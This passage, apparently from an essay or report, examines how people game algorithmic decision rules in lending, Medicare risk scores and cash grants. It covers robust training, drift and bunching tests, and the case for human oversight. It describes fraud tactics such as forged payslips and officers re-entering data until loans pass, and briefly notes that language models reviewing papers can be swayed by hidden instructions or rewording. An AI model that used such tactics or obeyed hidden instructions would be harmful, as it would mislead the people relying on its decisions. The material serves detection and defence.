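The same difficulty arises when an organisation compares totals. In an example from Chang and colleagues, one insurer reports a diagnosis for 10% of its members when the true rate is 5%. Another has sicker members and reports about 14% when the true rate is 12%. Anyone who sees only the reported rates will suspect the second insurer, yet half of the first insurer's reports are false, compared with about one in eight of the second's. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an analyst can't determine exactly how willing an insurer is to game the system from reported rates, because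 the true rate is unknown. The analyst can still rank insurers by estimating what each would have reported for the same people. In a test on artificial data, this method found the worst offenders with fewer audits than the alternatives did.

A more serious objection is that outcomes can expose manipulation without anybody opening a file. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, start from the fact that a real illness has consequences and a made-up one doesn't. Suppose that, where nobody has a reason to lie, people with a certain condition cost $5,000 a year more to treat than similar people without it. At one insurer, members reported to have the condition cost only $4,000 more than similar members. If the insurer reports every real case, and a share m of its reports are false, then

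(1 − m) × 5,000 = 4,000,

so m is 20%. Their general formula allows the effect of the condition to vary between patients, but it uses the same idea.

This method gives a rate of false reports but doesn't identify which ones are false. It also depends on comparison data that nobody has manipulated. Zapzalka and colleagues use traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, as an example. But *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, says doctors in traditional Medicare may not record every condition. Private insurers' fuller records might then include more cases that are mild and cost less to treat, and the method could count some of them as false.

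MedPAC has the same problem with national totals. It projects that risk scores in Medicare Advantage will be about 10% higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. Fraud is one cause and more thorough record-keeping is another, but MedPAC says the available data often can't separate them. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry* describes how the industry disputes MedPAC's findings on overpayment.

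The government can respond to a gap in the totals without knowing its cause. By law it reduces all Medicare Advantage risk scores, and the reduction for 2026 is 5.9%. According to MedPAC, scores are still about 4% too high after the reduction, which costs $22 billion. The reduction also takes too much from some insurers. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose scores were inflated by less than the reduction, while eight organisations had scores more than 20% above those in traditional Medicare. An across-the-board reduction penalises honest insurers for what others do, just as a lender's higher cut-off penalises honest applicants.

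Premise 5 survives the objection because outcome data comes from outside the model's inputs. But the objection does weaken the step from that premise to the need for people, since software can collect repayments and hospital bills. People still have to choose a fair comparison and decide whether a gap means fraud or better records, but that is much less work than reading files. Outcomes can also arrive too late. A lender waits months for defaults, and Björkegren and colleagues note that a social media platform may need years to learn that foreign actors gamed its rankings.

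### Watching a system and approving each decision

The argument supports watching the system, but it doesn't follow that a person has to approve every decision, because an organisation can check a sample of decisions to learn how much manipulation there is.

In Medicare Advantage, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, audits some diagnoses against medical records rather than approving each member's payment. CMS (2025) announced that it would audit all eligible plans, about 550 a year, up from about 60, and increase its staff of medical coders from 40 to about 2,000. *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (Ferraina, 2026), a memo from the agency's acting head of audits, sets the sample at 35 to 200 members per contract. At most, that is about 110,000 people out of some 35 million, or 0.3%. The agency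 plans to give its coders AI software, but a certified human coder will make every coding decision that could lead to a finding of overpayment.

Watching helps only if somebody acts on the results in time. Ferraina estimates likely overpayments at about $17 billion a year, and says the last significant recovery under these audits was of payments for 2007.

The lender's figures show why checking everything can be a poor use of people. Suppose 1% of its 70,000 approved files hide a true default risk of 30%. Each such loan loses $400 on average (a 30% chance of losing $1,800, less a 70% chance of earning $200). If a reviewer costs $8,000 a month and reads 500 files, each check costs $16. Then:

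| | Cost | Hidden bad risks found | Losses avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check all 70,000 approved files | $1,120,000 | 700 | $280,000 |
| Check 500 files drawn by chance | $8,000 | About 5 | About $2,000 |

Both options cost more than they directly save. But the 500 files also give the lender a rough estimate of how common manipulation is, which it can use to improve the rule or decide where to look next. Checking a file saves more than it costs only if the chance of manipulation is above 4%, so the lender should read the files it has some reason to suspect and a random sample of the rest.

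These figures optimistically assume that reviewers spot every manipulated file. By premise 5, a reviewer who sees only the application form and the forged payslip has no more information than the model. A lender that required a reviewer's signature on every loan but gave reviewers no time to phone employers would still miss good forgeries. The argument therefore implies that the lender should give its reviewers outside information before it gives them more files.

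Having a person approve each decision can still make sense when one mistake would cause a large loss or be impossible to undo. A bank might want a person to confirm a $50 million transfer even if fraud is rare. Robohub's condition allows for this, because a large enough penalty outweighs the cost of the check.

### A system that nobody wants to fool

A public hospital might take a drop of blood from every newborn and use a learned rule to screen for a rare, treatable disease. The parents want the true answer, the laboratory gets the same fee whatever the result, and no outsider gains from a wrong one. Premise 2 is therefore false, and the argument gives no reason to monitor for manipulation, but few people would conclude that the hospital can stop watching the software.

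One reason to keep people watching is that algorithms can fail without any manipulation. If a supplier changes the chemicals in the test, the readings may shift slightly and the rule may start to miss sick babies. Robohub argues that algorithms make mistakes even on routine cases with unbiased data, and that human supervisors provide a buffer when accuracy suddenly falls and can raise the alarm. It considers them especially useful when the damage takes time to appear, as it would with a disease that causes no symptoms for months.

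Accountability is another reason to keep people watching. If the software misses a sick child, the parents will want to know who chose the cut-off, who knew about the problem and who will put it right. The software can't be held responsible for any of this. UNU's article calls it "automated deniability" when responsibility spreads across technical systems until nobody is clearly accountable. Its example is high-frequency trading, but a hospital, a laboratory and a software supplier could blame one another in much the same way.

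Parents may also want to contest a result, perhaps because an older child had the disease and the software has cleared the new baby. They need a person who will listen to their reasons and can order a second test. The hospital can provide such a person without having anyone approve the other results.

Legitimacy concerns whether the people affected have good reason to accept the system's authority over them. Parents might accept an accurate blood test but still object if software alone decided whether to take a child into care. Someone who thinks that only a judge should make that decision won't change their mind because the software makes fewer mistakes. Legitimacy can require a person to make each decision, even where checking a sample of decisions would be enough to catch errors and manipulation.

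## Whether a model can be trained to withstand manipulation

The case for continued monitoring depends mainly on premise 3, that nobody can foresee every method of manipulation when training the model. Better training could therefore remove most of the reason for monitoring. Organisations already try to make models resistant by using only features that are hard to fake, keeping the rule secret, retraining on recent data, or training on examples of attacks. Economists have added a method that calculates how people will respond to a rule before anyone uses the rule, and have tested this method on real people.

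### Hard-to-fake features and secret rules

The simplest defence is to drop any feature that people can easily change, but this also loses information about honest applicants. In the data on Kenyan phone users that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) use in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, average battery level was one of the better predictors of a person's characteristics and one of the easier ones to change. They simulated ordinary rules that used only the behaviours that were hardest to fake. These rules were harder to game, but some predicted worse than before, and in extreme cases no remaining behaviour was predictive enough to use.

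A lender with a secret rule can keep using the useful features, but only until somebody works out the rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study which loans a phone-based lender approved. After several months he took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Secrecy delayed this attack, but it also meant the lender's losses came all at once. Secrecy also keeps honest applicants from learning how the lender judged them.

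### Retraining on recent data

Many organisations combine secrecy with retraining. After people adapt to a rule, the organisation fits a new one to their latest behaviour and its outcomes, so it learns about manipulation from decisions it has already got wrong.

The new rule may be no better, because people will respond to it too. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with three features, with half the people finding it ten times easier to fake than the rest did. The table gives the average squared error of each rule, first on the data used to fit it and then in use.

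| Rule | Error on training data | Error in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| Retrained 1,001 times | 1.57 | 1,101 |
| Strategy-robust (explained below) | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The original rule relies on the feature that is easiest to fake. People fake it, so retraining shifts weight to the other two features. People then fake those and leave the first one alone, so the first looks like a good predictor again. Every version looks excellent on its training data, so the usual test before launch does not reveal the problem.

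Björkegren and colleagues chose these settings to show how much damage manipulation can do. When they simulated retraining with the costs they had measured in Kenya, the retrained rule performed almost as well as the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds. Its performance then declined, and for one of the two characteristics they tried, it ended up worse than the original rule.

### Training on examples of attacks

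In adversarial training, the builder searches for altered inputs that fool the current model, trains the model to give the right answers on them, and repeats. In symbols, the builder chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average over all training cases of

max over δ in Δ of loss(θ; x + δ, y),

where x is the original input, y is the right answer, δ is an alteration and Δ is the set of alterations that the builder has decided to prepare for. For a filter that looks for banned images, Δ might contain every change too small for a person to notice. A model trained this way can become much harder to fool with such changes. But the training gives no assurance about anything outside Δ, such as a photograph of the banned image on somebody's screen.

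Training can't help with a perfect forgery. The two loan applicants described earlier have identical files, but one is honest, with a true risk of 6%, and the other is a forger, with a true risk of 30%. If the lender finds some old forgeries, adds them to its training data with their true outcomes, and learns that 1% of files like these are forged, the best score it can give both applicants is 0.99 × 6% + 0.01 × 30%, or 6.24%, which is still well below the 10% cut-off.

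Adversarial training also prepares a model for opponents who make the most damaging change they can, which suits spam filtering better than lending. A lender that prepared for the worst change every applicant could make would have to ignore much of what honest applicants tell it.

### Calculating the response in advance

Strategy-robust training uses the fact that people fake things only when it pays. It starts with a linear rule:

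π(x) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here π is the decision, such as the size of a payment. The x's are the behaviours that the organisation observes, the β's are their weights, and α is a fixed amount. Without any incentive, person i would show some natural level of behaviour k, written x̄ₖ. Moving it to xₖ costs

½ × cₖ × (xₖ − x̄ₖ)² / γᵢ,

where cₖ measures how hard the behaviour is to change and γᵢ measures how good this person is at gaming. The cost is quadratic, so a change twice as large costs four times as much. (The full model also lets a change in one behaviour make another cheaper or dearer to change.)

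The person wants the largest possible payment after subtracting this cost. One more unit of behaviour k adds βₖ to the payment, so they keep going until the next unit would cost that much. This gives

xₖ* = x̄ₖ + γᵢβₖ / cₖ.

Behaviour therefore shifts further when the rule rewards it more, when it is easier to change, and when the person is better at gaming the rule. Ordinary training picks the weights that minimise the average of (y − π(x̄))², where y is the right decision for each person. Strategy-robust training minimises the average of (y − π(x*))². Because x* depends on the weights, training must evaluate each candidate rule on the behaviour that rule would produce.

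This answers part of premise 3 well. The builder only has to foresee how much it costs people to inflate their number of calls, not how they will do it.

### An example with two features

Suppose a charity sets cash grants using phone data, and the right grant for each applicant is

$100 + 30x₁ + 20x₂.

The two behaviours are unrelated, and each x is how many standard deviations the applicant is from the average. The first behaviour predicts the right grant better than the second, but half the applicants can fake it, raising its x by d at a cost of $10 × d². The other half can't, and nobody can fake the second behaviour.

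Ordinary training produces the weights 30 and 20. An applicant who can fake by an amount d then nets 30d − 10d² dollars, which is largest at d = 1.5. At that point they spend $22.50 and get an extra $45.

With a weight of w on the first behaviour, faking adds w²/20 to the grants of those who can do it. The charity can reduce every grant by w²/40 to keep the average right, which leaves the fakers with w²/40 too much and everyone else with w²/40 too little. The average squared error is therefore

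(30 − w)² + (w²/40)².

The first term is the information the charity loses by moving w away from 30, and the second is the damage from faking. Their sum is smallest at w = 20. The table compares the resulting rules by root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error), which gives the typical size of a mistake in dollars.

| Rule | Fixed amount | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Error if nobody fakes | Error once people respond |
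| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | $100 | 30 | 20 | $0 | $32 |
| Hard-to-fake feature only | $100 | 0 | 20 | $30 | $30 |
| Strategy-robust | $90 | 20 | 20 | $14 | $14 |

The better predictor loses a third of its weight but is still worth using. But the robust rule doesn't stop the faking, and applicants who can't fake get $10 too little on average.

Faking makes the grants less accurate because some people can fake more easily than others. If everyone could fake equally well, all grants would rise by $45, and the charity could correct the error exactly by subtracting $45 from each. Applicants would still waste $22.50 each. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report the same pattern in a simulation in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They also show that faking can make decisions more accurate if the people who find it easiest should get more, in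 which case their method puts more weight on the behaviour.

Retraining does fairly well in this example, but it doesn't find the best rule. The weight on the first behaviour goes from 30 to 19, then 24, then 22, and settles at about 23. If the charity starts from the robust weight of 20 and refits the rule to the gamed data, it gets a weight of 24, and using that weight leads to more faking. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, describe this as a problem of commitment, because the best policy gives manipulable data less weight than seems right once the data are in. An analyst who retrains a robust rule in the ordinary way may therefore make it less robust.

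### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested the method in the same Kenyan experiment that measured how hard phone habits are to change. They ran it with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. Their app recorded more than 1,000 facts about how each of the 1,557 participants used their phone, such as when they made calls and which apps they opened. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid small rewards instead. The typical weekly payout was close to the size of a digital loan in Kenya at the time (about $5).

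The researchers first measured how much money it took to change each behaviour. In some weeks, participants got a flat payment and behaved as they normally would. In others, the app offered each person a randomly chosen amount for a randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Some amounts were negative, so people lost money by doing more. Because the offers were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the money.

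Their estimates imply that paying a typical participant one cent per action would lead to about 29 extra texts sent in a week, but only two extra outgoing calls and about one extra incoming call. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people it guessed were of a certain type, such as high earners or intelligent people. The researchers tried eight types, and the rule for each used at most three behaviours. They randomly chose whether a participant faced a standard or a strategy-robust rule, and whether the rule was disclosed. Participants with a disclosed rule saw the formula in plain words and could move sliders to see what they would earn.

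The standard rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts, and deducted money for outgoing texts. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are a little harder to change.

People were better at gaming the rule when it was disclosed. With disclosure, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 38.5% when the rule was secret, though most of the individual estimates were too noisy to be conclusive. The next table shows the root mean squared error in the payments, averaged over all eight characteristics.

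| | Standard rules | Strategy-robust rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected if nobody gamed | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Measured, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Measured, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23%. An organisation that switched to robust rules when it disclosed them would have an error 9.3% higher than with secret standard rules. Disclosure raised the robust rules' own error by about 11%. These figures differ between drafts. Björkegren and colleagues put them at 23% and about 8% in 2020, while Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, put them at 17% and 6%. In each version, robust training removed more than half of the error that disclosure added.

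With disclosed rules, the robust method's error was 11% lower than the standard method's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.495). Some participants had also taken part in the earlier cost measurements, which might have made the method look better than it was, but excluding those who had been paid for the same behaviours hardly changed the result.

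The experiment is good evidence that robust training can work on people who are trying to game a rule, but it probably overstates the average benefit. The researchers favoured characteristics for which the two methods gave clearly different rules, and they acknowledge that these may be more sensitive to manipulation than most. The phone data were also weak predictors to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. Each challenge lasted a week, which is too short to test secrecy against somebody like the fraudster with 30 SIM cards, who spent months studying his lender.

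### Other rules and language models

Many deployed models are more complex than the Kenyan rules. The 2023 draft extends the method to decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose an employer's tree selects people with high grades, and also a few people with lower grades whose CVs contain the word "leadership". Checking for the word slightly improves decisions on old applications. But once applicants know about the check, they all add the word and the tree accepts everyone, so strategy-robust training leaves the check out.

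Simple rules also have theoretical support. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* proves that, in its setting, for any non-linear rule there is a linear one that guarantees the decision maker at least as good a result. Finding the best linear rule can still take an impractical amount of computing.

Recent work has relaxed some assumptions about the cost of manipulation, but not all. In numerical tests, Alhanouti and colleagues found that a classifier was more accurate when its training accounted for its own effect on that cost. Their method chose weights that kept the cost high. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) studies a classifier that updates as applicants arrive one by one, each knowing the current version. The paper's algorithm still needs the cost of manipulation as an input.

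A builder would probably struggle to supply that input for a language model, because a text has no short list of features that can each be rated by how hard they are to change. The results from peer review also suggest that resistance to one tactic does not necessarily protect against another. A model that ignores hidden instructions may still be swayed by rewording like Gal's, which contains no instructions. A builder could train a model on thousands of reworded abstracts, but would first have to distinguish manipulation from honest editing.

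### What training leaves to monitor

A robust rule depends on good estimates of what it costs people to fake each feature. As a cheaper alternative to a field experiment, Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the US, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses were generally too low and only loosely related to the measured costs (a correlation of 0.30). But training on them still cut the predicted error of disclosed income rules from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 achieved with the measured costs. The guesses made no real difference for rules predicting intelligence. Rough estimates may therefore be enough in some cases, as long as they steer the rule away from the features that are easiest to fake.

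Market prices can also help estimate the cost of manipulation. The 2023 draft cites rates of $6 for 1,000 Instagram likes and $25 for 1,000 Twitter retweets. Costs are harder to estimate for an organisation that already uses a rule, because its records of "natural" behaviour may include years of gaming. The method can still use such records if the organisation varies its rule at random, but the results depend more on the model's assumptions.

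The estimates also describe only the people who took part. A sample of ordinary phone owners is unlikely to include a professional fraudster, and an advertising campaign could bring the lender applicants who are better at gaming the rule than its earlier ones. The calculation covers only people who change their own features in response to the rule, so it leaves out an employee who edits the records or a group that floods a platform with false reports about a rival.

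Costs can also change after training, as in the earlier example of a business that calls people for a small fee. Suppose something similar halves the cost of faking in the charity's case, from $10 × d² to $5 × d². Applicants who can fake now raise the first behaviour by two standard deviations instead of one, and the robust rule's typical error rises from $14 to about $24. The charity's weights were right when it chose them, but it won't discover that they are now wrong unless it measures the costs again or checks some of its decisions.

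## What to measure in a deployed system

Any organisation that uses a learned rule, such as the charity, can look for signs of manipulation in six places: the inputs to the rule, the scores, the decisions, the later outcomes, complaints and appeals, and intelligence from outside. The table gives examples for the online lender.

| Signal | What manipulation might look like | How soon it shows | What else could cause it |
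| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Dozens of applicants name the same small employer | The same day | The employer is hiring |
| Scores | A pile of applicants just above the cut-off | Days or weeks | Honest efforts to qualify |
| Decisions | One broker's clients nearly always get loans | Weeks | The broker turns weak applicants away |
| Outcomes | Borrowers default more often than their scores predict | Months, or a year or more | A recession |
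| Complaints and appeals | People report loans that somebody took out in their names | Weeks, if they notice | Borrowers who forgot a loan or regret it |
| Outside intelligence | A forum post explains which answers get a loan | Sometimes before anyone tries it | Boasts, scams and old advice |

A lender can see a model's inputs and scores immediately, but changes in them can have many innocent explanations. Defaults are better evidence of harm, though they take longer to appear.

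### Inputs

The lender can compare this month's applications with the ones it used to fit the rule, one feature at a time. Watching only the average predicted risk can miss changes. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, point out that two features can shift in ways that cancel out, so the average hardly moves. They also advise checking both the raw values and the groups a scorecard puts them into. The surge of stated incomes between $3,100 and $3,200 in the earlier example would barely show in a count of all stated incomes between $3,000 and $4,000.

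Manipulation can also change the correlations between features. An applicant who inflates their income on the form doesn't usually move to a more expensive flat, so the correlation between stated income and rent may weaken while the average of each stays about the same. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes a measure of this change called correlation shift. It compares the correlation between each pair of numeric variables in the old and new data, then combines the differences into a single number. The measure would miss an applicant who inflates income and rent together.

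Inputs can change a lot without any manipulation or change in risk. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a scorecard treats people with more than two credit enquiries in the last two months as high risk. A new lender enters the market and looks up everybody's record to plan its advertising. Each person gains an enquiry, and many now look riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Stability measures react to this as they would to a real change in the customers, so somebody still has to find out what caused the change.

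### Scores and the population stability index

Credit analysts most often measure such changes with the population stability index (PSI). They sort the scores into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band now with the share when they built the rule:

PSI = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds nothing if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen. By a rule of thumb that du Pisanie and colleagues trace to a textbook, a value under 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead.

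Suppose the lender also offers a cheaper loan with a stricter cut-off, which half the applicants used to miss. As in the earlier points example, higher scores mean safer borrowers. After advice on how to qualify spreads online, the shares change as follows:

| Score band | Old share | New share | Added to the index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the cut-off | 50% | 44% | 0.008 |
| Just above the cut-off | 10% | 18% | 0.047 |
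| Well above the cut-off | 40% | 38% | 0.001 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.056 |

The index is about 0.056, well under the usual alarm level of 0.1, so a lender that relied on the rule of thumb would do nothing. Yet the share of applicants in the band just above the cut-off has nearly doubled. If 10,000 people apply in a month, 800 more than before fall in that band, where a few points make the difference between a loan and a refusal.

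Other measures give different results on the same figures. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe one that takes the largest relative change in any band. Here it is 0.8, because one band rose from 10% to 18% of applicants. The lender would choose its own alarm level, and most sensible levels would flag this change. But tiny bands can also trigger the alarm, since a band with five applicants doubles when five more arrive. Another measure, the share of the two distributions that overlaps, is easy to explain to a manager, but here it is 92%, which sounds reassuring despite the shift.

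A lender that replaces the rule of thumb with a statistical test still needs to know whether a change is large enough to matter and where in the scores it happened. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) provides standard errors for the index, so that analysts can test whether a change is larger than chance would produce. With 10,000 applicants, three bands and no real change, the index would exceed about 0.0006 in only one month out of 20, so 0.056 is far beyond chance. But in large samples, nearly every change is statistically significant, even a small one. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 customers among whom the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the idea that nothing changed (p = 0.0015), although few lenders would care about the difference.

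Narrower bands help to locate a change, but they can make the index infinite. In the earlier example, where everyone with a true score from 56 to 59 bought their way up to 60, one-point bands would show exactly what had happened. But four of those bands would be empty, and the index would be infinite because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

### Bunching tests

A bunching test uses only the scores near the cut-off. If applicants can't control their scores exactly, about as many should land just above the cut-off as just below it. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) describes a simple version that counts the cases on each side within a narrow window and treats each case as a coin toss. If 60 out of 100 cases are above the cut-off, chance alone would put 60 or more there about 3% of the time. If 600 out of 1,000 are above it, the probability of 600 or more by chance is less than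 one in a billion.

The coin-toss version can mislead if scores near the cut-off are naturally more common on one side. The economist Justin McCrary's 2008 test allows for this by estimating a curve of how common each score is on each side of the cut-off, then checking whether the two curves meet there. The test flags a sudden jump at the cut-off but not a gentle slope.

The test has found manipulation in real programmes. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that, in the Colombian benefits scheme mentioned earlier, a sharp break in the poverty scores appeared exactly at the eligibility threshold when local officials received the formula. The break was larger where elections for mayor were more competitive. Before officials had the formula, some politicians had manipulated the timing of the interviews around elections, which does not make scores bunch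 at the threshold. In Georgia, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found households bunching at a threshold for welfare benefits.

When cases pile up at a cut-off, people are responding to it, but they may be doing so honestly. The US government lends money to households after disasters and requires them to pledge their home as security for loans above a certain amount. Collier, Ellis and Keys (2023), in *The Cost of Consumer Collateral*, estimate from the bunching at this threshold that the median borrower would give up 40% of the loan to avoid pledging the home. These borrowers don't have to lie, because they can ask for a smaller loan. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026), which extends McCrary's test to decisions that depend on several scores at once, also warns that a break in the distribution of scores doesn't identify its cause.

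The test can also miss manipulation. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) considers teachers who can adjust marks precisely. If one teacher lifts students just over a pass mark and another pushes different students just under it, the piles on the two sides can offset each other. This is less of a concern for the lender because nearly all applicants want to move in the same direction. A bigger concern is that a forger who knows the lender looks for piles near the cutoff can avoid the check by aiming a few points higher, with some extra effort or expense.

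### Decisions and the attempts behind them

The lender can count its approvals, refusals and overrides by branch, broker and employee. It should also record the attempts that came before each decision, because the final version of a file may look normal.

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 loan applications at a large European bank. Loan officers entered each applicant's information, and software accepted or refused the application. The officers could not override a refusal, but they could change what they had entered and ask for a new score. Their bonuses depended on how much they lent, not on whether customers repaid.

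In one case, an officer entered debts of €23,000 and the software refused the loan. The officer cut the debts to €10,000, raised the monthly income by €50, and got an approval. The officer then tried €19,000, got another refusal, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

Officers made an average of 1.83 attempts per application. They made more when the first attempt failed, and the number jumped at the cut-off. When the bank tightened the cut-off in January 2009, the jump moved to the new cut-off. This is much better evidence of manipulation than a cluster of cases at the cut-off alone, because there is no reason to expect a change in the customers to follow the cut-off.

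Berg and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts went with a 10% to 15% higher default rate, after they allowed for differences between loans, customers and officers. Defaults were also more common when officers had spent less time on each attempt. Some of the extra attempts could still have been honest corrections, but if they all were, the loans should have defaulted no more often than others with similar final figures.

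The bank could easily have missed all this. Its official systems kept only the last attempt for each application, and the full record survived in one risk-management system that the bank rarely used. In the full record, 20% of attempts fell short of the cut-off, compared with 13% of final attempts. The online lender could make the same mistake if its website let applicants revise their income and saved only the last version.

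### Later outcomes

The most direct test of a score is whether approved cases turn out as it predicted. If the lender makes 1,000 loans to people whose scores imply a 6% risk of default, it should see about 60 defaults, give or take 15. If a tenth of those borrowers actually have a 30% risk despite their scores, it should see about 84, which is too many to attribute to chance.

This check is much weaker when manipulation is rare. If only 1% of the files hide a 30% risk, the expected number of defaults rises from 60 to 62.4. The lender would need about 39,000 loans with the same score to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. A good result therefore puts an upper bound on the damage from manipulation, but doesn't show that no manipulation is happening.

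A gap in defaults may also come from something other than gaming, such as a recession. A recession will probably raise defaults in most score bands, whereas gaming should raise them most just above the cut-off, where extra points are worth most. The pattern is only a clue, because a recession may also raise defaults most among the weakest borrowers, who are in that same band.

A cluster of cases just above a threshold is stronger evidence of manipulation when those cases also have worse outcomes. In *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, Garmaise (2015) found that many more American mortgage borrowers reported assets just above a round number than just below it. Those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, when the average rate was 20%. Where nobody had verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points. Adding this pattern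 to a risk model helped it find bad loans but also made it label some safe ones as risky, because a borrower who really has $50,100 reports the same figure as one who made it up.

#### Outcomes that arrive late

A lender that counts defaults over 12 months, as du Pisanie and colleagues describe, can't fully check its prediction for a loan until a year after making it. At 70,000 loans a month, our lender would make 840,000 loans before it had full results for the first month's batch.

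Like lenders, operators of other machine-learning systems often don't have the right answers while a system is running, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications. They therefore track changes in the inputs and predictions as a substitute for measuring accuracy. This works badly against good forgeries, which leave both looking ordinary.

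The lender can get some early warning by comparing new loans with older ones at the same age. If 0.5% of borrowers used to miss their first payment and 1% do now, the lender can investigate without waiting a year. But this is better at catching people who never meant to pay. Someone who overstated their income but struggles through eight months of payments won't show up in the first month's figures.

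#### Outcomes that never arrive

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The bank that Berg and colleagues studied had repayment records for 116,969 loans, fewer than half the number of applications, partly because some customers withdrew.

This completely hides one kind of damage that manipulation causes. Suppose forgers often claim to work for small building firms, and the lender's next rule penalises everyone who makes that claim. The lender then refuses honest builders. Because they have no loans to repay, the lender never finds out that they would have repaid, and the repayment rate on approved loans may even rise.

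One remedy is to approve a few refused applicants at random and see whether they repay. By the figures in the first section, 25,000 of the 30,000 people the lender refuses each month would have repaid. Lending to a random refused applicant therefore loses about $133 on average, or about $40,000 for 300 loans. Those 300 loans would let the lender estimate the default rate of the whole refused group to within about four percentage points. That is precise enough to test the rule as a whole, but the sample would include too few builders to estimate their default rate precisely.

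Records from other lenders are a cheaper source of data on refused applicants, since some of them borrow elsewhere. But those loans may carry a much higher interest rate, and the records omit applicants who find no lender.

### Complaints, appeals and outside intelligence

People who get a loan by cheating don't complain, so complaints about manipulation come mostly from the people it harms. A man may learn from a debt collector that somebody borrowed in his name. In the earlier example of mass reporting, the rival whose posts disappear has good reason to appeal. If the platform used to reverse 5% of such removals and now reverses 20%, its users' reports have probably become a worse guide to which posts break the rules, although a badly worded new rule could also raise the reversal rate.

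The number of complaints depends on how easy it is to complain. A lender that makes its complaint form harder to find will get fewer complaints. Applicants can also use appeals to manipulate the system, since someone who forged one payslip can forge another to support an appeal. A sudden run of appeals with the same wording might come from a business that sells them or a charity that provides a template.

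Outside intelligence includes forums where people trade tricks, websites that sell forged documents, and warnings from other lenders. It can arrive before any damage is done. A warning from an earlier victim might have come in time to stop the fraudster with 30 SIM cards. He took all the money in one day, so repayment records would have come too late.

Much of what people post is wrong, out of date or an attempt to sell something, but a lender can still use a tip to decide what to look for and from what date. If a post on 3 March advises people to say they work for the government, the lender can count how many applicants said so before and after that day, and ask some of the later ones for proof. Timing also made the Colombian break convincing, since it coincided with the release of the formula.

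### Separating gaming from a changed population

A change in a score's distribution may mean that people are cheating, that they have really improved, or that different people are applying. Analysts use causal methods to try to tell these apart by estimating what the data would look like if only one thing had changed.

Zapzalka and colleagues apply their method for estimating false diagnoses to loans as well. Suppose a rule rewards applicants who have a job. Some people find work in order to qualify, and others just say they have. The lender compares how much a reported job reduces defaults now with how much a job reduced them before the rule existed. The general formula, which allows a job to matter more for some people than for others, is:

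share of false reports = (expected effect − observed effect) / effect for people without a job

For example, suppose the old data imply that a job should reduce the risk of default by 10 percentage points among people like those who now report one. In the new data, people who report a job default only 7 points less often than similar people who don't. If a job would reduce the risk by 12 points for a typical applicant without one, each person who falsely reports a job lacks that 12-point reduction. The share of reported jobs that are false is then (10 − 7) / 12, or 25%.

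Zapzalka and colleagues tested this method on records of 30,000 credit card customers, to which they added simulated jobs, lies and defaults. Their estimates stayed close to the true rate of lying regardless of how many applicants really found work. An anomaly detector failed because the false reports looked plausible. The estimates became noisy when having a job had little effect on default, so the method needs an outcome that depends strongly on the feature.

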